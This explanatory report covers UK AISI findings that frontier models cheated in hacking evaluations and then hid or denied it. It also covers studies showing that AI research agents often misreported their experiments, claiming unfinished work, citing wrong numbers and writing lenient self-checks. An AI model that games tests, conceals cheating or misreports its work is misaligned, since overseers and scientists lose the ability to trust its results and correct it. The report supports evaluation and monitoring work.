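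The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests. It counts a model as cheating if the model takes a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each of five models.

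These figures include only detected failures. AISI says that the separate AI model it used to read the transcripts may have missed some attempts. It may have missed more by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because AISI did not have full access to their reasoning. With this many runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could easily be.

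When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought either. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any of its published scores. Outside testers often lack the time for such reviews. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

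*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) described a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is plausible, since AISI had found no clear link between cheating and capability and thought that training methods mattered a great deal. But detected cheating can also fall because models hide it better, so testers also need to check that their monitors still catch known examples.

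### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results, so a lab's research may contain errors that no employee made. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, measured how often this happens. Ten scientists, most with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted each one, with no time limit. Their instructions stated the standards in advance, including that the numbers in their papers had to match the experimental logs.

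Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not done in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, but 104 papers would still have failed if passing 90% of the items had been enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed.

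An agent can overlook its own mistake when it checks its work. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the schedule instead of the original plan, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 papers and found overly lenient self-checking of this general kind in 58.

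An "integrity failure" is not necessarily a fabrication, and most of the false numbers were not invented. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), annotators traced a sample of numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files and found 53 that the evidence did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files, but as the result of something else. In one paper, for example, the agent credited its new method with a score that belonged to the method it was trying to beat. The other six appeared nowhere in the files, though the agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

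A program that only searches the files for each number would have accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported ones. A checker therefore has to establish which experiment produced each number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does this, and people confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct, so a lab should investigate the numbers it rejects without assuming they are wrong.

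The figure of 114 also depends on which model does the grading. The official judge was GPT-6 Astra, which is a concern because the same model came out best. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it too found the fewest faults in the work of OpenAI's agents. But it passed 12 papers, while the official judge had passed six. Nobody has had human experts settle the disagreements, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

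As with plagiarism by a model, any misconduct would lie with the people who publish the paper. A lab that knows how often agents misreport their own experiments, and publishes an agent's results without checking them, takes a known risk. As a simple precaution, Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having software copy each number into the paper directly from a labelled results file, so that the agent never retypes it. That would prevent most of the misattributed numbers they found, although a correctly copied number can still come from a bad experiment.
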